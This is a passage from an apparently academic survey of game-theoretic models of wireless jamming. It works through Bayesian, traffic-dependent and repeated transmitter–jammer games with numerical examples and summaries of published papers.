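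Now suppose each node is malicious with probability *b*. A selfish node sends if its cost is below *s*, and a malicious one jams if its cost is below *m*. The other node transmits with probability (1 − b)s + bm, so the selfish threshold satisfies s = 1 − (1 − b)s − bm. Jamming helps only when the other node is selfish and sending, so m = (1 − b)s. These equations give s = 1/(2 − b²) and m = (1 − b)/(2 − b²).

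If the two types are equally likely, the selfish node sends when its cost is below 0.57, while the malicious node jams only when its cost is below 0.29. The selfish node's throughput is the square of its threshold, or about 0.33. If the nodes knew each other's types but not their costs, it would be 0.25 against either type. Uncertainty about types raises throughput by about 30%, but selfish nodes also send at costs that would keep them silent if types were known.

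### Unknown channels

Many modern radio links use OFDM (orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing), which splits a band into many narrow channels and sends data on all of them at once. When such a link is jammed, its performance depends partly on how well the user's signal and the jamming each travel on every channel. These quantities, called channel gains, change as people and objects move, and neither side can easily measure the other's.

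*Jamming in wireless networks under uncertainty* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Garnaev, 2009) uses total SINR as the user's payoff and assumes that the user knows only the probability distribution of the channel gains. In every version of the game, the jammer spreads its power to bring the best channels down to the same level, as low as its power allows, and the user spreads its power over those channels. According to the abstract, if the user's gains are independent of the jammer's, the strategies depend on the user's gains only through their average.

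On each channel, the payoff is the user's gain times the user's power, divided by noise plus the jammer's gain times the jammer's power. The payoff is proportional to the user's gain, so the user needs to know only the average of that gain. The jammer's gain is in the denominator, where high and low values do not cancel out, so the user has to consider its whole distribution.

The game is harder to solve when one side knows its own gains and the other does not. Garnaev, Hayel and Altman (2012), in *A Bayesian Jamming Game in an OFDM Wireless Network*, solved it for two types of transmitter, or of jammer, each with its own set of gains. They again use the total SINR as the payoff, on the grounds that voice systems adjust their rate to the SINR and that the ratio between the two stays within 20% of its median from 16 to 256 kilobits per second. Unlike capacity, this payoff has no diminishing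 returns for the transmitter, which would put all its power on the best channel if the jammer did not level the channels out.

When both sides know all the gains, the transmitter uses each jammed channel in proportion to its own gain there divided by the jammer's. (Garnaev and colleagues print this ratio upside down in their statement of the known case, but their formulas for unknown transmitter gains have it the right way up.)

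If the jammer does not know the transmitter's gains, the two transmitter types use mostly different channels. When the jammer has enough power to jam every channel, the two types share at most one. The ratio of their gains would have to equal one fixed number in any channel they shared, and Garnaev and colleagues assume that this ratio differs from channel to channel.

Their example has five channels, a transmitter with 3 units of power, a jammer with 5, and noise of 1. The jammer's gain is 1 everywhere. One time in ten the transmitter's gains are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and otherwise they are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rare type uses the first two channels, the common type uses the last four, and they meet on the second. Working through the formulas, the jammer puts 4.5 of its 5 units on the last three channels, where the common type has most of its power. The rare type is left almost alone and gets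 a total SINR of 9.6. It would get 4.3 if the jammer recognised it. The common type gets 4.8, barely more than the 4.7 it would get from a jammer that knew. Calculating the other cases from the same model shows how much the transmitter's knowledge of its channels is worth:

| Who knows the transmitter's gains | Transmitter's average SINR |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 4.53 |
| Both sides | 4.63 |
| Only the transmitter | 5.28 |

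Knowing its own channels is worth 2% to the transmitter if the jammer knows them as well, and 16% if the jammer does not.

Uncertainty matters less in their second example, where the transmitter does not know the jammer's gains. The transmitter's gains are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the five channels. The jammer's are 1 on every channel with probability 0.1, and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 otherwise. Both types of jammer attack all five channels, and the transmitter's average SINR is 2.18, compared with 2.21 if it knew the jammer's gains. Garnaev and colleagues conclude that different types of jammer use the same channels at equilibrium, but their theorem allows exceptions. If each type is strong on a different channel and has little power, each jams only the channel where it is strong.

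Sometimes a node does not need to know the missing fact. In the earlier game with two equally good channels and a payoff measured in capacity, each side splits its power evenly however much the other has. Amariucai and Wei found a less obvious case in fixed-rate links, where each side chooses how much power to give each codeword. At equilibrium both may choose at random, so neither knows the other's power for the current codeword, but each must still divide its own power within the codeword as the channel gets stronger and weaker. Amariucai and Wei prove that each side can do so as if the other had one particular amount, matched to its own, and that the division stays optimal even if the true amount is different.

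### What the user wants

A jammer may also not know whether a user needs a high data rate, as for a file transfer, or low latency, as for an emergency call. *A jamming power control game with unknown user's communication metric* (Garnaev and Trappe, 2024) models a jammer that knows only the probability that the user is of one kind or the other. The ordinary user wants a high SINR, and the emergency user wants low latency, modelled as 1/SINR. The jammer tries to lower the ordinary user's SINR or raise the emergency user's latency. Each player's payoff also falls as it uses more power.

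In their example each unit of power costs the user 1 and the jammer 2, and latency counts ten times as much as SINR. For the weaker of the two jamming channels they consider, the formulas give these equilibria:

| Probability that the user is ordinary | Jammer's power | Emergency user's power | Emergency user's latency | Ordinary user's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.07 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
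| 0.5 | 0.60 | 3.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

When the jammer expects an emergency user, it jams hard, and a user who is actually ordinary stays silent because the benefit of sending no longer justifies the power. The jammer eases off as an emergency becomes less likely. Once the probability of an ordinary user passes about 0.58, the jammer settles at the jamming level where the benefit of sending just offsets the power an ordinary user uses, and stays there as that probability rises. Both types of user therefore do better when the jammer expects ordinary traffic, which gives an emergency user a reason to look like an ordinary one.

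Garnaev and Trappe also consider an emergency user that acts as a Stackelberg follower, choosing its power after seeing the jamming. In the first row of the table, this lowers the user's latency from 0.60 to 0.32 and the jammer's power from 2.07 to 0.33. When both move at once, the jammer treats the user's power as fixed, so it expects more jamming to delay the message in full proportion. When the jammer moves first, it expects the user to raise its power in response and cancel part of the harm, so it gains less from each unit of jamming.

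### Whether the other side is watching

Garnaev and Trappe's jammer knows whether the user can react, but in *A Jamming Game with Rival-Type Uncertainty* (Garnaev, Petropulu and colleagues, 2020), a player does not know whether its rival can. According to the abstract, the rival may be "smart" and act as a Stackelberg follower, or "regular" and choose as in an ordinary Nash game, and the player knows only the probability of each type.

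In the simplified power game from the last section, the transmitter used 10 units of power against a regular jammer, for a payoff of zero, and 2.5 units against a smart one, for a payoff of 0.25. If both kinds are equally likely and the transmitter cannot tell them apart, it uses 5.6 units and its payoff is 0.19 against either. That is more than the 0.125 it would average if it knew the type. Not knowing helps because the transmitter uses less power than it would against a known regular jammer, in case it is being watched, and a regular jammer, knowing this, uses less power too.

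### Planning for an average opponent

A designer who has only probabilities for the jammer's costs or channels can use a Bayesian Stackelberg game, or replace each unknown with its average and solve the ordinary game. *Stackelberg Game Approaches for Anti-jamming Defence in Wireless Networks* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compares the two. The user is the leader, and both players' payoffs depend on the SINR and the cost of power. In the Bayesian game, players who do not know the channel gains and power costs exactly average their payoffs over the possible values. In the paper's simulation, the user's transmission rate was higher in the Bayesian game than in the game that used only average values.

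Planning for the opponent's average cost can fail badly when the opponent's response changes abruptly. In the random-access example, a transmitter that commits to sending slightly less than 30% of the time deters a jammer whose cost is 0.3. Suppose the cost is either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability. A transmitter that plans for the average of 0.4 sends slightly less than 40% of the time. This deters the high-cost jammer, but the low-cost one jams every slot. On average, the transmitter's payoff is 0.12 and it delivers 0.2 packets per slot. A transmitter that considers both possible costs sends just under 30% of the time and deters both jammers. Its payoff is 0.24 and it delivers 0.3 packets per slot.

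When responses are smoother, it may matter little whether a transmitter plans for the average jammer or considers each possible one. In the power game with a watching jammer, suppose the jammer's cost per unit is either 0.02 or 0.18. A transmitter that plans for the average of 0.1 uses 2.5 units of power and gets a payoff of 0.197, while one that considers both possibilities uses 2 units and gets 0.200. The first has the higher SINR, 0.45 against 0.40, because it uses more power. A user that handles its uncertainty correctly gets the best average payoff against a given pattern of responses, but not necessarily a higher rate. Jia, Xu and colleagues compared rates, so their result may depend on the simulation settings.

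Similarly, the user's rate rose in the simulation when the jammer misjudged the user's power. A user that does not trust its probabilities can use a security strategy instead.

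## How does irregular packet traffic affect a jammer?

Most of the jamming games described so far assume the transmitter always has packets to send, but real traffic is often irregular. A sensor may report only when something happens, and a phone may send nothing for minutes. A jammer that transmits while the transmitter's queue is empty wastes energy because there is no packet to block.

### What knowing the traffic is worth

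In an invented example, a transmitter has enough energy to send in half of all slots, which it picks at random, and a jammer has enough to jam 40% of slots. A jammer that cannot tell which slots are in use spreads its jamming evenly, so each packet has a 60% chance of arriving and throughput is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 packets per slot. A jammer that hits only used slots blocks 0.4 of the 0.5, which leaves a throughput of 0.10. The difference of 0.20 is the share of slots that were empty when the first jammer jammed them.

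The same calculation for other amounts of traffic, with the jammer still limited to 40% of slots, gives these results:

| Share of slots the transmitter uses | Throughput, jammer cannot tell which | Throughput, jammer hits only used slots |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the transmitter uses every slot, knowing which slots carry packets doesn't help the jammer because there are no silent slots to avoid. This knowledge helps most when the transmitter uses exactly as many slots as the jammer can attack. With lighter traffic, the informed jammer blocks every packet and has energy left over.

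The silent slots protect the transmitter only if the jammer cannot predict them. A sensor that reports in every second slot also leaves half the slots silent, but a jammer would soon find the pattern.

### Seeing the queue and hearing the transmission

A jammer might learn about the traffic by finding out whether a packet is waiting, or by listening for the transmission itself. In random access, a node with a packet does not always send it, so knowing that a packet is waiting is less useful than detecting the transmission. Suppose the transmitter has a packet in 62.5% of slots and sends in 80% of those, so that it transmits in half of all slots. A jammer that sees the queue but not the transmission never attacks when the queue is empty, but one in five of its attacks still falls in a slot with no transmission. It blocks 0.32 packets per slot and leaves a throughput of 0.18, compared with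 0.10 for a jammer that detects each transmission in time to attack it.

The jammer's sensor also makes errors. If it catches every transmission but also reports a transmission in a fifth of the silent slots, only five in six reports are correct, and throughput rises to 0.17. If it instead misses a fifth of the transmissions but gives no false alarms, throughput stays at 0.10, because the jammer still detects as many packets as it has energy to attack. A jammer with little energy therefore loses more from false alarms than from missed packets.

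A jammer must also be able to store energy until a packet appears. *Performance Analysis of a MIMO System with Bursty Traffic* (2021) models a transmitter with several antennas, random packet arrivals and a queue. The jammer collects energy from its surroundings in chunks that arrive at random, each enough for one attack, and stores it in a battery that is unlimited in one version of the model and limited in the other. In the invented example, suppose a chunk arrives in 40% of slots and the jammer detects every transmission. With an unlimited battery, the jammer uses every chunk and throughput is 0.10. If the battery holds only one chunk, the jammer loses any energy that arrives while the battery is full, and throughput rises to 0.21.

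Simulations and measurements both show that a jammer's effect depends on which time slots it attacks. *AntiJam* (2010) tests a channel-sharing protocol against reactive jammers that can attack only a limited share of any 100 consecutive slots. Throughput was lowest when the jammer attacked every busy slot until it reached its limit, and attacks on idle slots made little difference.

*Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) studies a jammer that gets its traffic information from the network it attacks, a mobile network built to the O-RAN open standards, which include an interface called Y1 for sharing analytics with other software. With traffic present 75.4% of the time, a jammer guided by these data transmitted 73% of the time and corrupted 61.5% of the data blocks. A jammer that switched on at random transmitted 56% of the time and corrupted 34.5%. Part of this gap comes from the first jammer's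 greater activity. About 62% of the blocks that the random jammer hit must have failed, so at 73% activity it would have corrupted about 45%. The traffic data account for the remaining 16 percentage points.

In another test, the jammer could transmit only a quarter of the time. When it attacked only the data stream with the highest bandwidth, it cut the bit rate by up to 18.1%, more than a random jammer or one that targeted lighter streams. To keep its traffic secret, a network therefore has to protect its statistics as well as its radio signals.

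### Traffic uncertainty as a defence

Sagduyu, Berry and Ephremides (2010), in *Wireless jamming attacks under dynamic traffic uncertainty*, model jamming as a game in which packets arrive at random. Transmitters and jammers choose their transmission probabilities under energy and delay constraints. The paper derives the maximum feasible throughput when jammers know the queue state and when they do not. In models with queues, this usually means the highest arrival rate the transmitter can serve without its queue growing forever. The paper also models jammers that misjudge the queue state because traffic is random, and jammers that sense the channel before attacking.

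Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that jammers uncertain about the queues cannot effectively raise the transmitters' average energy use and cannot lower the feasible throughput. They therefore propose traffic dynamics as a defence against denial of service.

In the first example above, an uninformed jammer does reduce throughput, from 0.50 to 0.30. But that jammer has a fixed allowance of energy and nothing better to do with it. If jamming has a cost, the jammer may decide that attacking a mostly silent channel is not worthwhile. The random-access game with a sending cost of 0.2 and a jamming cost of 0.3 shows the effect. Suppose now that a packet is present in a slot only with some probability, which both sides know, and that it expires if it does not arrive in that slot. Equilibrium throughput is then:

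| Probability that a packet is present | Jammer cannot see whether a packet is present | Jammer can see whether a packet is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the first row, as in the earlier game with few selfish nodes, targets are too scarce to make jamming worthwhile, so the uninformed jammer never jams and every packet arrives. This strong form of the conclusion holds here as long as packets are present in fewer than 30% of slots. Above that level, the transmitter holds back some packets and sends in 30% of slots, the jammer jams 80% of the time, and throughput falls to the backlogged level of 0.06. Uncertainty still doubles throughput at a packet probability of 0.5, but without a jammer the transmitter would deliver 0.50.

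*Jamming games for power controlled medium access with dynamic traffic* (2010), a companion paper by Sagduyu, Berry and Ephremides, also considers traffic, this time with nodes that choose their power. Power control can change who benefits from irregular traffic. In the simplified power game with simultaneous moves, a backlogged transmitter used 10 units of power, the jammer used 9, and the SINR was 1. If the transmitter has a packet only half the time and the jammer cannot tell when, the transmitter uses 20 units for each packet and the jammer still uses 9 in every slot, so the SINR of each packet doubles to 2. The transmitter's payoff remains zero, but the jammer uses twice as much power as it would if it could see the packets.

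Sagduyu and colleagues extend their random-access analysis from one transmitter and one jammer to several of each, and then to many subchannels at several access points. In simple examples, the two extensions have opposite effects on the jammer. If three nodes each transmit independently in 20% of slots, the shared channel is silent 51% of the time, compared with 80% for one node. Collisions occur in 10% of slots, and a jammer gains nothing by attacking those, but 38% of slots contain a single packet that an attack could stop. The busier channel therefore gives a jammer more targets, even if it knows nothing about any node's queue.

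More subchannels make the jammer's task harder. In the earlier example, the transmitter uses half the slots and the jammer can attack 40% of them. If the transmitter also picks one of five subchannels at random for each packet, and the jammer can block only one at a time, an uninformed jammer reduces throughput to 0.46. Even a jammer that knows exactly when each packet will go out reduces it only to 0.42, because it picks the right subchannel one time in five.

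### Queues that fill up

The packets in the priced random-access example expire. If the transmitter instead keeps each failed packet and tries again, an attack in one slot increases traffic in later slots. *Communication Through Jamming over a Slotted ALOHA Channel* (Bhadra, Bodas and colleagues, 2008) studies this dependence in slotted ALOHA, a simple form of random access in which nodes send in fixed time slots without first listening to the channel. Two intruders communicate by jamming or not jamming other users' packets, which gives them a two-symbol code, and ordinary collisions act as noise. Blocked packets go back into the queues, so the intruders' past signals affect how often the channel is in use later. The paper derives bounds on the rate at which the intruders can communicate.

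Jamming weakens traffic uncertainty as a defence because blocked packets stay in the queue and must be sent again. Suppose packets arrive in 20% of slots and the transmitter sends whenever its queue is not empty. Without jamming, it uses 20% of slots. If the jammer blocks 40% of slots at random, each packet needs 1.67 attempts on average, and the transmitter uses a third of all slots. If the jammer blocks 80%, each packet needs five attempts on average, and the transmitter uses every slot. The transmitter is then backlogged, so the jammer no longer needs to know anything about its queue.

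Suppose a jammer gains 1 for each failed transmission, which wastes the transmitter's energy and delays the packet, and loses 0.3 for each attack. Light jamming produces a net loss because most attacks hit slots with no transmission. Blocking more than a third of slots becomes worthwhile because the jamming itself creates enough traffic to attack. A jammer that plans ahead would therefore start attacking, while one that considers only the next slot never would.

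### Pacing and its delay

The transmitter can prevent this by making the same commitment that deterred the jammer in the Stackelberg version of the backlogged game. When it has a packet, it sends slightly less than 30% of the time, no matter how long its queue is. This works even against a jammer that sees the queue.

The cost is delay. If packets arrive in 20% of slots and the transmitter sends at once, each takes one slot. With pacing, a packet waits for those ahead of it and then for its own turn, and takes eight slots on average. The delay rises steeply as arrivals approach the sending rate:

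| Share of slots in which a packet arrives | Average delay, sending at once | Average delay, paced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 slot | 4.5 slots |
| 20% | 1 slot | 8 slots |
| 25% | 1 slot | 15 slots |

A limit on delay therefore also limits throughput. If packets may take no more than four slots on average, the paced transmitter can accept arrivals in at most 6.7% of slots, compared with nearly 30% with no limit. An emergency message or a machine's control signal may not be able to wait that long.

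Pacing and random arrivals both fail against a jammer that detects each packet and attacks before it ends, whether or not the queue was empty a moment earlier. The defence has to leave such a jammer too little time to react or make its detection less certain. A jammer that needs 0.3 milliseconds to detect a signal and start transmitting can ruin a packet that lasts 1 millisecond but not one that lasts 0.25. However, addresses and other overhead take up a larger share of a shorter packet.

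Dummy packets make it harder for a jammer to tell which slots carry real data. In the first example, a transmitter that sent dummies in the half of the slots it had left silent would make every slot look used. The jammer, still limited to 40% of slots, would waste half its attacks on dummies, and throughput would rise from 0.10 to 0.30. The transmitter would use twice as much energy. Copies of real packets would mislead the jammer equally well, and a copy sometimes arrives when the original does not. Neither method would help against a jammer with enough energy to attack every slot.

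### A file to send before time runs out

How much a jammer gains by delaying a packet depends on what happens if the packet is late. *Jamming Game in a Dynamic Slotted ALOHA Network* (Garnaev, Hayel and colleagues, 2012) models a transmitter with a file of *N* packets and a limited but unpredictable time to send them, as when two moving devices are briefly within range. The transmitter earns a reward *R* only if the whole file arrives in time. No new packets arrive, and the number remaining is a changing state of the game that both sides know.

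In each slot the transmitter sends with probability *p* at a cost C_T per attempt, and the jammer jams with probability *q* at a cost C_J. The contact continues to the next slot with probability λ. (The text describes the contact time as having a mean of 1/λ, but the equations use λ as the probability of continuing.) Let V_i be the value of the game with *i* packets left. Then

V_i = max over *p*, min over *q*, of [−C_T·p + C_J·q + p(1 − q)·λV_{i−1} + (1 − p(1 − q))·λV_i], with V_0 = R.

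The last two terms cover the possible outcomes of a slot, one packet fewer or no change. The gain from getting one packet through is D = λ(V_{i−1} − V_i). If both costs are lower than D, both players randomise, with p = C_J/D and q = 1 − C_T/D. These are the formulas from the one-slot game, with D replacing the packet's value of 1. They imply that C_T·p + C_J·q = C_J however many packets are left. Garnaev and colleagues call this a conservation law, because the transmitter is always less active when the jammer is more active.

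The probabilities themselves change a great deal as the file shrinks. Solving the equations for R = 1, λ = 0.9 and both costs equal to 0.01 gives:

| Packets left | Transmitter sends | Jammer jams |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 34% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

When seven or more packets are left, neither side acts, because the reward is too far off to justify sending. The jammer concentrates on the end of the file, since stopping the last packet makes all the earlier ones worthless.

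With one packet left, the value of the game is 0.099, or about a tenth of the reward, but the packet has only a 0.14% chance of arriving. Almost all the value comes from the jammer's penalty for using energy, which a zero-sum game must count as a gain for the transmitter. Garnaev and colleagues present the value as an extension of channel capacity, but it can be high even when hardly any data arrive.

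If the jamming cost is 0.099 or more, the jammer never jams and the value with one packet left is 0.89. Blocking one packet would then gain the jammer only about 0.1, because the transmitter would try again, with the cost of one more attempt and a 10% risk that contact ends first.

In an extension, the channel switches at random between a good state, in which an unjammed packet always arrives, and a bad state, in which it may still fail. The same law holds in each state when both players randomise. At some costs, the jammer attacks only in the good state, because packets in the bad state may fail without jamming.

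A radio's battery charge can also change over time and limit when it transmits. Altman and Więcek, in *Applications of Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games to Multiple Access Control*, study a very large population of phones with no jammer. Each phone's battery is full, almost empty or empty. A phone with a full battery can send at low power or at high power, which drains the battery sooner. A high-power packet can get through only if no competing phone is using high power, and a low-power packet only if no competing phone is sending.

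If a phone faces two competitors on average, a quarter of phones are sending at high power and a tenth have empty batteries, the formulas give a 61% chance of avoiding a clash at high power and 17% at low power. Packets can also fail without a clash, more often at low power. At equilibrium, phones with full batteries all use high power, all use low power, or mix the two, depending on the costs. Each phone needs to know only what share of phones is in each state, not the state of any particular rival. Altman and Więcek note that the model could also record whether a phone has anything to send, but this would make the calculations longer.

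### Freshness

When a sensor reports a changing quantity, the age of the receiver's latest information may matter more than the number of packets that arrive. The age of information is the time since the most recently received update was generated, a measure that *Information Latency* (2026) adapts from communications to economics. The age of incorrect information refines this by measuring how long the receiver's belief has been wrong, since an old reading does no harm if nothing has changed.

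Age depends on when a jammer attacks as well as how often, so a regulator or designer who looks only at throughput can miss differences in age. Suppose a sensor sends a new reading in every slot, so the jammer gains nothing from knowing its traffic, and the jammer can attack 40% of slots. Whether it attacks at random or in regular bursts, 60% of readings arrive. The average age is 1.7 slots if the attacks fall at random, 2 slots if the jammer attacks four slots in a row out of every ten, and 9.2 slots if it attacks 40 in a row and then rests for 60.

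The length of such bursts depends on how the model limits the jammer. *Fully Energy-Efficient Randomized Backoff* (2023) limits packet arrivals and jammed slots together to a fixed fraction of every window of a given length, and lets an adversary place them anywhere within the window. This replaces random traffic with the worst case, and the protocol's guarantees imply limits on the backlog even if packets keep arriving indefinitely. In the sensor example, a shorter window helps because it forces the jammer to spread out its attacks.

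Information can also become stale without a jammer. In *Static and Repeated Cooperative Games for the Optimization of the AoI* (2025), two devices decide whether to update a central computer. Sending is a device's best choice when the other stays silent and its own information is older than a threshold that depends on its costs. The game has up to three equilibria in fixed strategies and one in which both devices choose at random whether to send, depending on how the ages compare with the thresholds. A jammer that kept both devices' information older than their thresholds could make them compete for the channel, and any collisions would add to the delay the jammer caused directly.

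*Harvest and Jam* (2025) looks for the best attack on sensors whose readings a remote computer uses to estimate the state of a system. The jammers run on harvested energy, and the chance that a reading arrives depends on their power and on channel strengths that vary over time. The sensors do not adapt their power, whereas the earlier defences that Zhang criticised assumed a fixed jammer. Letting the sensors respond would turn the problem into a Markov game, which *Harvest and Jam* leaves for later work.

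*A dynamic transmitter-jammer game with asymmetric information* lets both sides choose when to act. The transmitter observes a randomly varying quantity and decides in each time slot whether to send its current value. The jammer can detect a transmission but can't see the value, and it can attack only a limited number of times. If the transmitter sends only unusual values, because the receiver can guess the ordinary ones, the jammer can infer that any transmission is worth attacking. Sending some ordinary values too would hide the important ones but use more energy.

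## What happens when the two sides meet repeatedly and learn?

A sensor that shares a channel with a jammer for an hour may face it in thousands of time slots. Unlike a player in a one-shot Bayesian game, it can revise its initial beliefs as it goes. Each action affects both the current payoff and what the opponent believes and does later.

### Revising a belief

In the earlier two-node random-access example, suppose each node is malicious with probability 0.5. A selfish node then sends 60% of the time, and a malicious one jams in every slot. A selfish node sends a packet, and the packet fails. A malicious neighbour would have caused this failure with certainty, and a selfish one with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the neighbour is malicious is now

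(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625.

If the neighbour behaves the same way throughout, the probability that the neighbour is malicious rises to 0.74 after a second failure and to 0.93 after a fifth. A single success lowers the probability to zero, because a malicious neighbour would have jammed the packet.

Real channels give weaker evidence. Suppose a fifth of packets fail on a free channel because the signal fades, and the jammer misses one slot in twenty. A failure then raises the probability that the node is malicious only to 0.59, and a success lowers it to 0.11. A malicious node can still look much less suspicious by letting an occasional packet through.

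### Why a jammer may hold back

In the two-channel example, a transmitter that puts the probability of a jammer at 1/4 always uses the better channel, A, and the jammer, if there is one, blocks it. If the game lasts two slots and the jammer blocks A in the first, the failed packet reveals that a jammer is present. The transmitter then chooses its channel at random in the second slot and delivers 2/3 of a unit on average.

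If the jammer does nothing in the first slot, the transmitter delivers 2 units and has no reason to suspect a jammer. It uses A again, the jammer blocks it, and nothing arrives. When both slots matter equally, waiting is a mistake for the jammer, because the transmitter delivers 2 units in total instead of the 2/3 it would deliver if attacked immediately. But if the data in the second slot are worth five times as much, the transmitter's weighted total is 3.3 under an immediate attack and 2 under a delayed one. Waiting is better for the jammer whenever the later data are worth more than three times the earlier data, so a quiet channel is poor evidence that an important message will get through.

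### The Cheater and the Saboteur

*Smart Jammer and LTE Network Strategies in An Infinite-Horizon Zero-Sum Repeated Game* (Aziz, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies concealment in LTE, the fourth-generation mobile phone standard. LTE phones and base stations coordinate through control signals, which a jammer can attack without touching the data. The jammer is either a Cheater, a subscriber that drives other users away to get more capacity for itself, or a Saboteur, which aims to do as much damage as possible. The jammer knows its own type, but the base station knows only the probability of each.

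The jammer can stay inactive or attack one of four combinations of control signals. The base station can operate normally, strengthen its pilot signals (which phones need to decode data), throttle everyone's data rate, change frequency or reset its timing. Aziz and colleagues simulated a network to find the payoff for each pair of actions. The game is zero-sum, and the jammer's payoff is −1 when it is inactive and the network operates normally.

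In a single round against a known Cheater, the base station throttles, and the Cheater attacks the pilots and the channel that carries the phones' own control messages. The Cheater's payoff is −2.0553, because throttling removes the extra capacity it wanted. Against a Saboteur making the same attack, throttling is the worst response, because it causes the harm the Saboteur wants and raises the Saboteur's payoff to −0.46. A base station that knows it faces a Saboteur operates normally 59% of the time and resets its timing otherwise. The Saboteur then mixes two other attacks, for a payoff of −0.9887.

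The Saboteur therefore gains if the base station mistakes it for a Cheater. The payoffs imply that switching to the Cheater's attack lowers the Saboteur's payoff by only about 0.0003 per round if the base station keeps to its strategy for a known Saboteur, and raises it by 0.53 if the base station responds by throttling.

A Saboteur gains nothing by posing as a Cheater when the probability of a Cheater is below about 0.24, because the base station then does best to operate normally. If both types make the Cheater's attack, the base station's best response is to change frequency when that probability is between 0.24 and 0.32, and to throttle when it is higher. Simulations of the repeated game agree with this calculation. In them, the Saboteur posed as a Cheater as long as the initial probability of a Saboteur was at most 0.75, and so that of a Cheater was at least 0.25.

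Each round in those simulations counted for only a tenth as much as the one before, so the jammer had little reason to plan ahead. It still posed because it lost so little by doing so. When each round counted for three tenths as much as the one before, the limit rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

A real Cheater made the same attack in every round, whatever the initial probabilities. When the probability of a Cheater started at 0.05, seeing this attack raised it to 0.25, where it stayed. By Bayes' rule, a rise to 0.25 implies that a Saboteur makes the Cheater's attack about 16% of the time.

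Aziz and colleagues compared two strategies for the base station. The first adapts to the jammer's past attacks. The base station cannot use Bayes' rule because it does not know how likely each type of jammer is to make each attack. Instead, it keeps a running score for each type, comparing its own losses with the level it can guarantee, and then plans four rounds ahead. The second strategy ignores past attacks and mixes the responses to a known Cheater and a known Saboteur in proportion to their initial probabilities.

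The adaptive strategy was almost optimal against a Cheater if the initial probability of a Cheater was at least 0.35. It did very badly against a Saboteur until the initial probability of a Saboteur reached 0.7, because it responded to the Saboteur's pretence. Below that level, the strategy that ignored the past did better. The strategy that ignored the past also does not need to identify each attack, whereas the adaptive strategy assumes that the base station does so without error. Both strategies assume that the base station already knows a jammer is present.

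### Bluffing a rival off the spectrum

The Saboteur hides its type to provoke the wrong response. A player can also build a reputation that keeps its rival from acting at all. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith, 2007) analyses this for the owner of a band and a newcomer that wants to use it, neither of which is a jammer. In each period the newcomer decides whether to enter. If it does, the owner either spreads its power over both of the band's channels or uses one and leaves the other free.

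The owner knows how strongly the newcomer's signal interferes with its reception, but the newcomer does not. The owner prefers to spread its power if the interference is weak and to share if it is strong. In the case that allows a bluff, entering is worth the power it takes the newcomer only if the owner shares.

Suppose the owner's power is ten times the noise and the newcomer's signal reaches the owner's receiver at half the strength of the owner's own. Under the capacity formulas, the owner's rate is 2.58 alone, 1.73 if the two share and 1.28 if both spread their power. In a single period, the owner would share. Over two periods, sharing twice gives it about 3.5. If it instead spreads its power in the first period, and the newcomer takes this as a sign of weak interference and stays away in the second, the owner gets about 3.9.

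In a longer game, the owner may never have to bluff. Suppose the newcomer would break even on a single entry if the probability that the owner always spreads were *d*. In the equilibrium that Adlakha and colleagues found, with *t* periods left, the newcomer enters if it believes this probability is below d^t and stays out if it believes it is above. With d = 0.5, an initial probability of 0.1 and 20 periods, the newcomer stays out for the first 17 and learns nothing in that time.

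The newcomer enters in the 18th period, when the threshold of 0.5³ = 0.125 first exceeds its 0.1 probability that the owner is aggressive. An owner that would rather share then bluffs one time in three. If the newcomer sees the owner spread its power, it raises that probability to 0.25. If the newcomer had known from the start that the owner preferred sharing, it would have entered in every period, and their combined rate would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.58. This result assumes that the newcomer cares only about the current period. A newcomer that planned ahead might enter early to find out whether the owner was aggressive.

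A jammer could bluff in the same way. In the random-access example, a transmitter that sends slightly less than 50% of the time deters a jammer whose cost per attack is 0.5. But if the transmitter thinks the cost could also be 0.3, the jammer could attack anyway to make its cost seem lower. Each attack costs 0.5 and saves the jammer almost as much on average, so the jammer loses little by bluffing. A transmitter that concludes the cost is 0.3 will cut its sending to just under 30% of the time, and the jammer can then stop attacking.

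### Chasing a moving receiver

A player can gain as much from hiding its position as from hiding its type. *Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players* (Perin and Badia, 2023) considers a receiver and a jammer that choose positions along a line from an access point. If noise is negligible and the signals travel through free space, the receiver's payoff is the square of the ratio of its distance from the jammer to its distance from the access point. In the paper's simulations, both players stay between 10 and 50 metres from the access point.

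If the jammer and the receiver each pick one position without seeing the other's, the formulas give 16.7 metres as the jammer's position. The receiver goes to the near end one time in six and otherwise to the far end, for a payoff of 0.44. The jammer could announce its position without losing anything, but if the receiver revealed its position, the jammer would go to the same spot and the receiver would get zero.

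Perin and Badia then let the players move five metres at a time, and used learning algorithms to find their strategies in three versions of the game. When the players take turns and see each other's positions, the receiver's payoff is 13/144, or about 0.09. The receiver moves back and forth between 10 and 15 metres, and the jammer follows one step behind. When they move at the same time and know each other's previous positions, the payoff is about half that, which Perin and Badia explain by the jammer's ability to anticipate the receiver's moves. Part of the difference probably comes from the rules, because taking turns always gives the receiver an interval before the jammer catches up.

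The receiver does best when neither side can see the other. The jammer then mostly stays 15 to 20 metres from the access point, near its position in the one-move game, and the receiver goes either very close to the access point or far from it.

### Fictitious play

Players that don't know each other's strategies have to learn them. In fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past actions and plays the best response to their frequencies. Each player therefore needs to see what the opponent did in every round and to know its own payoffs.

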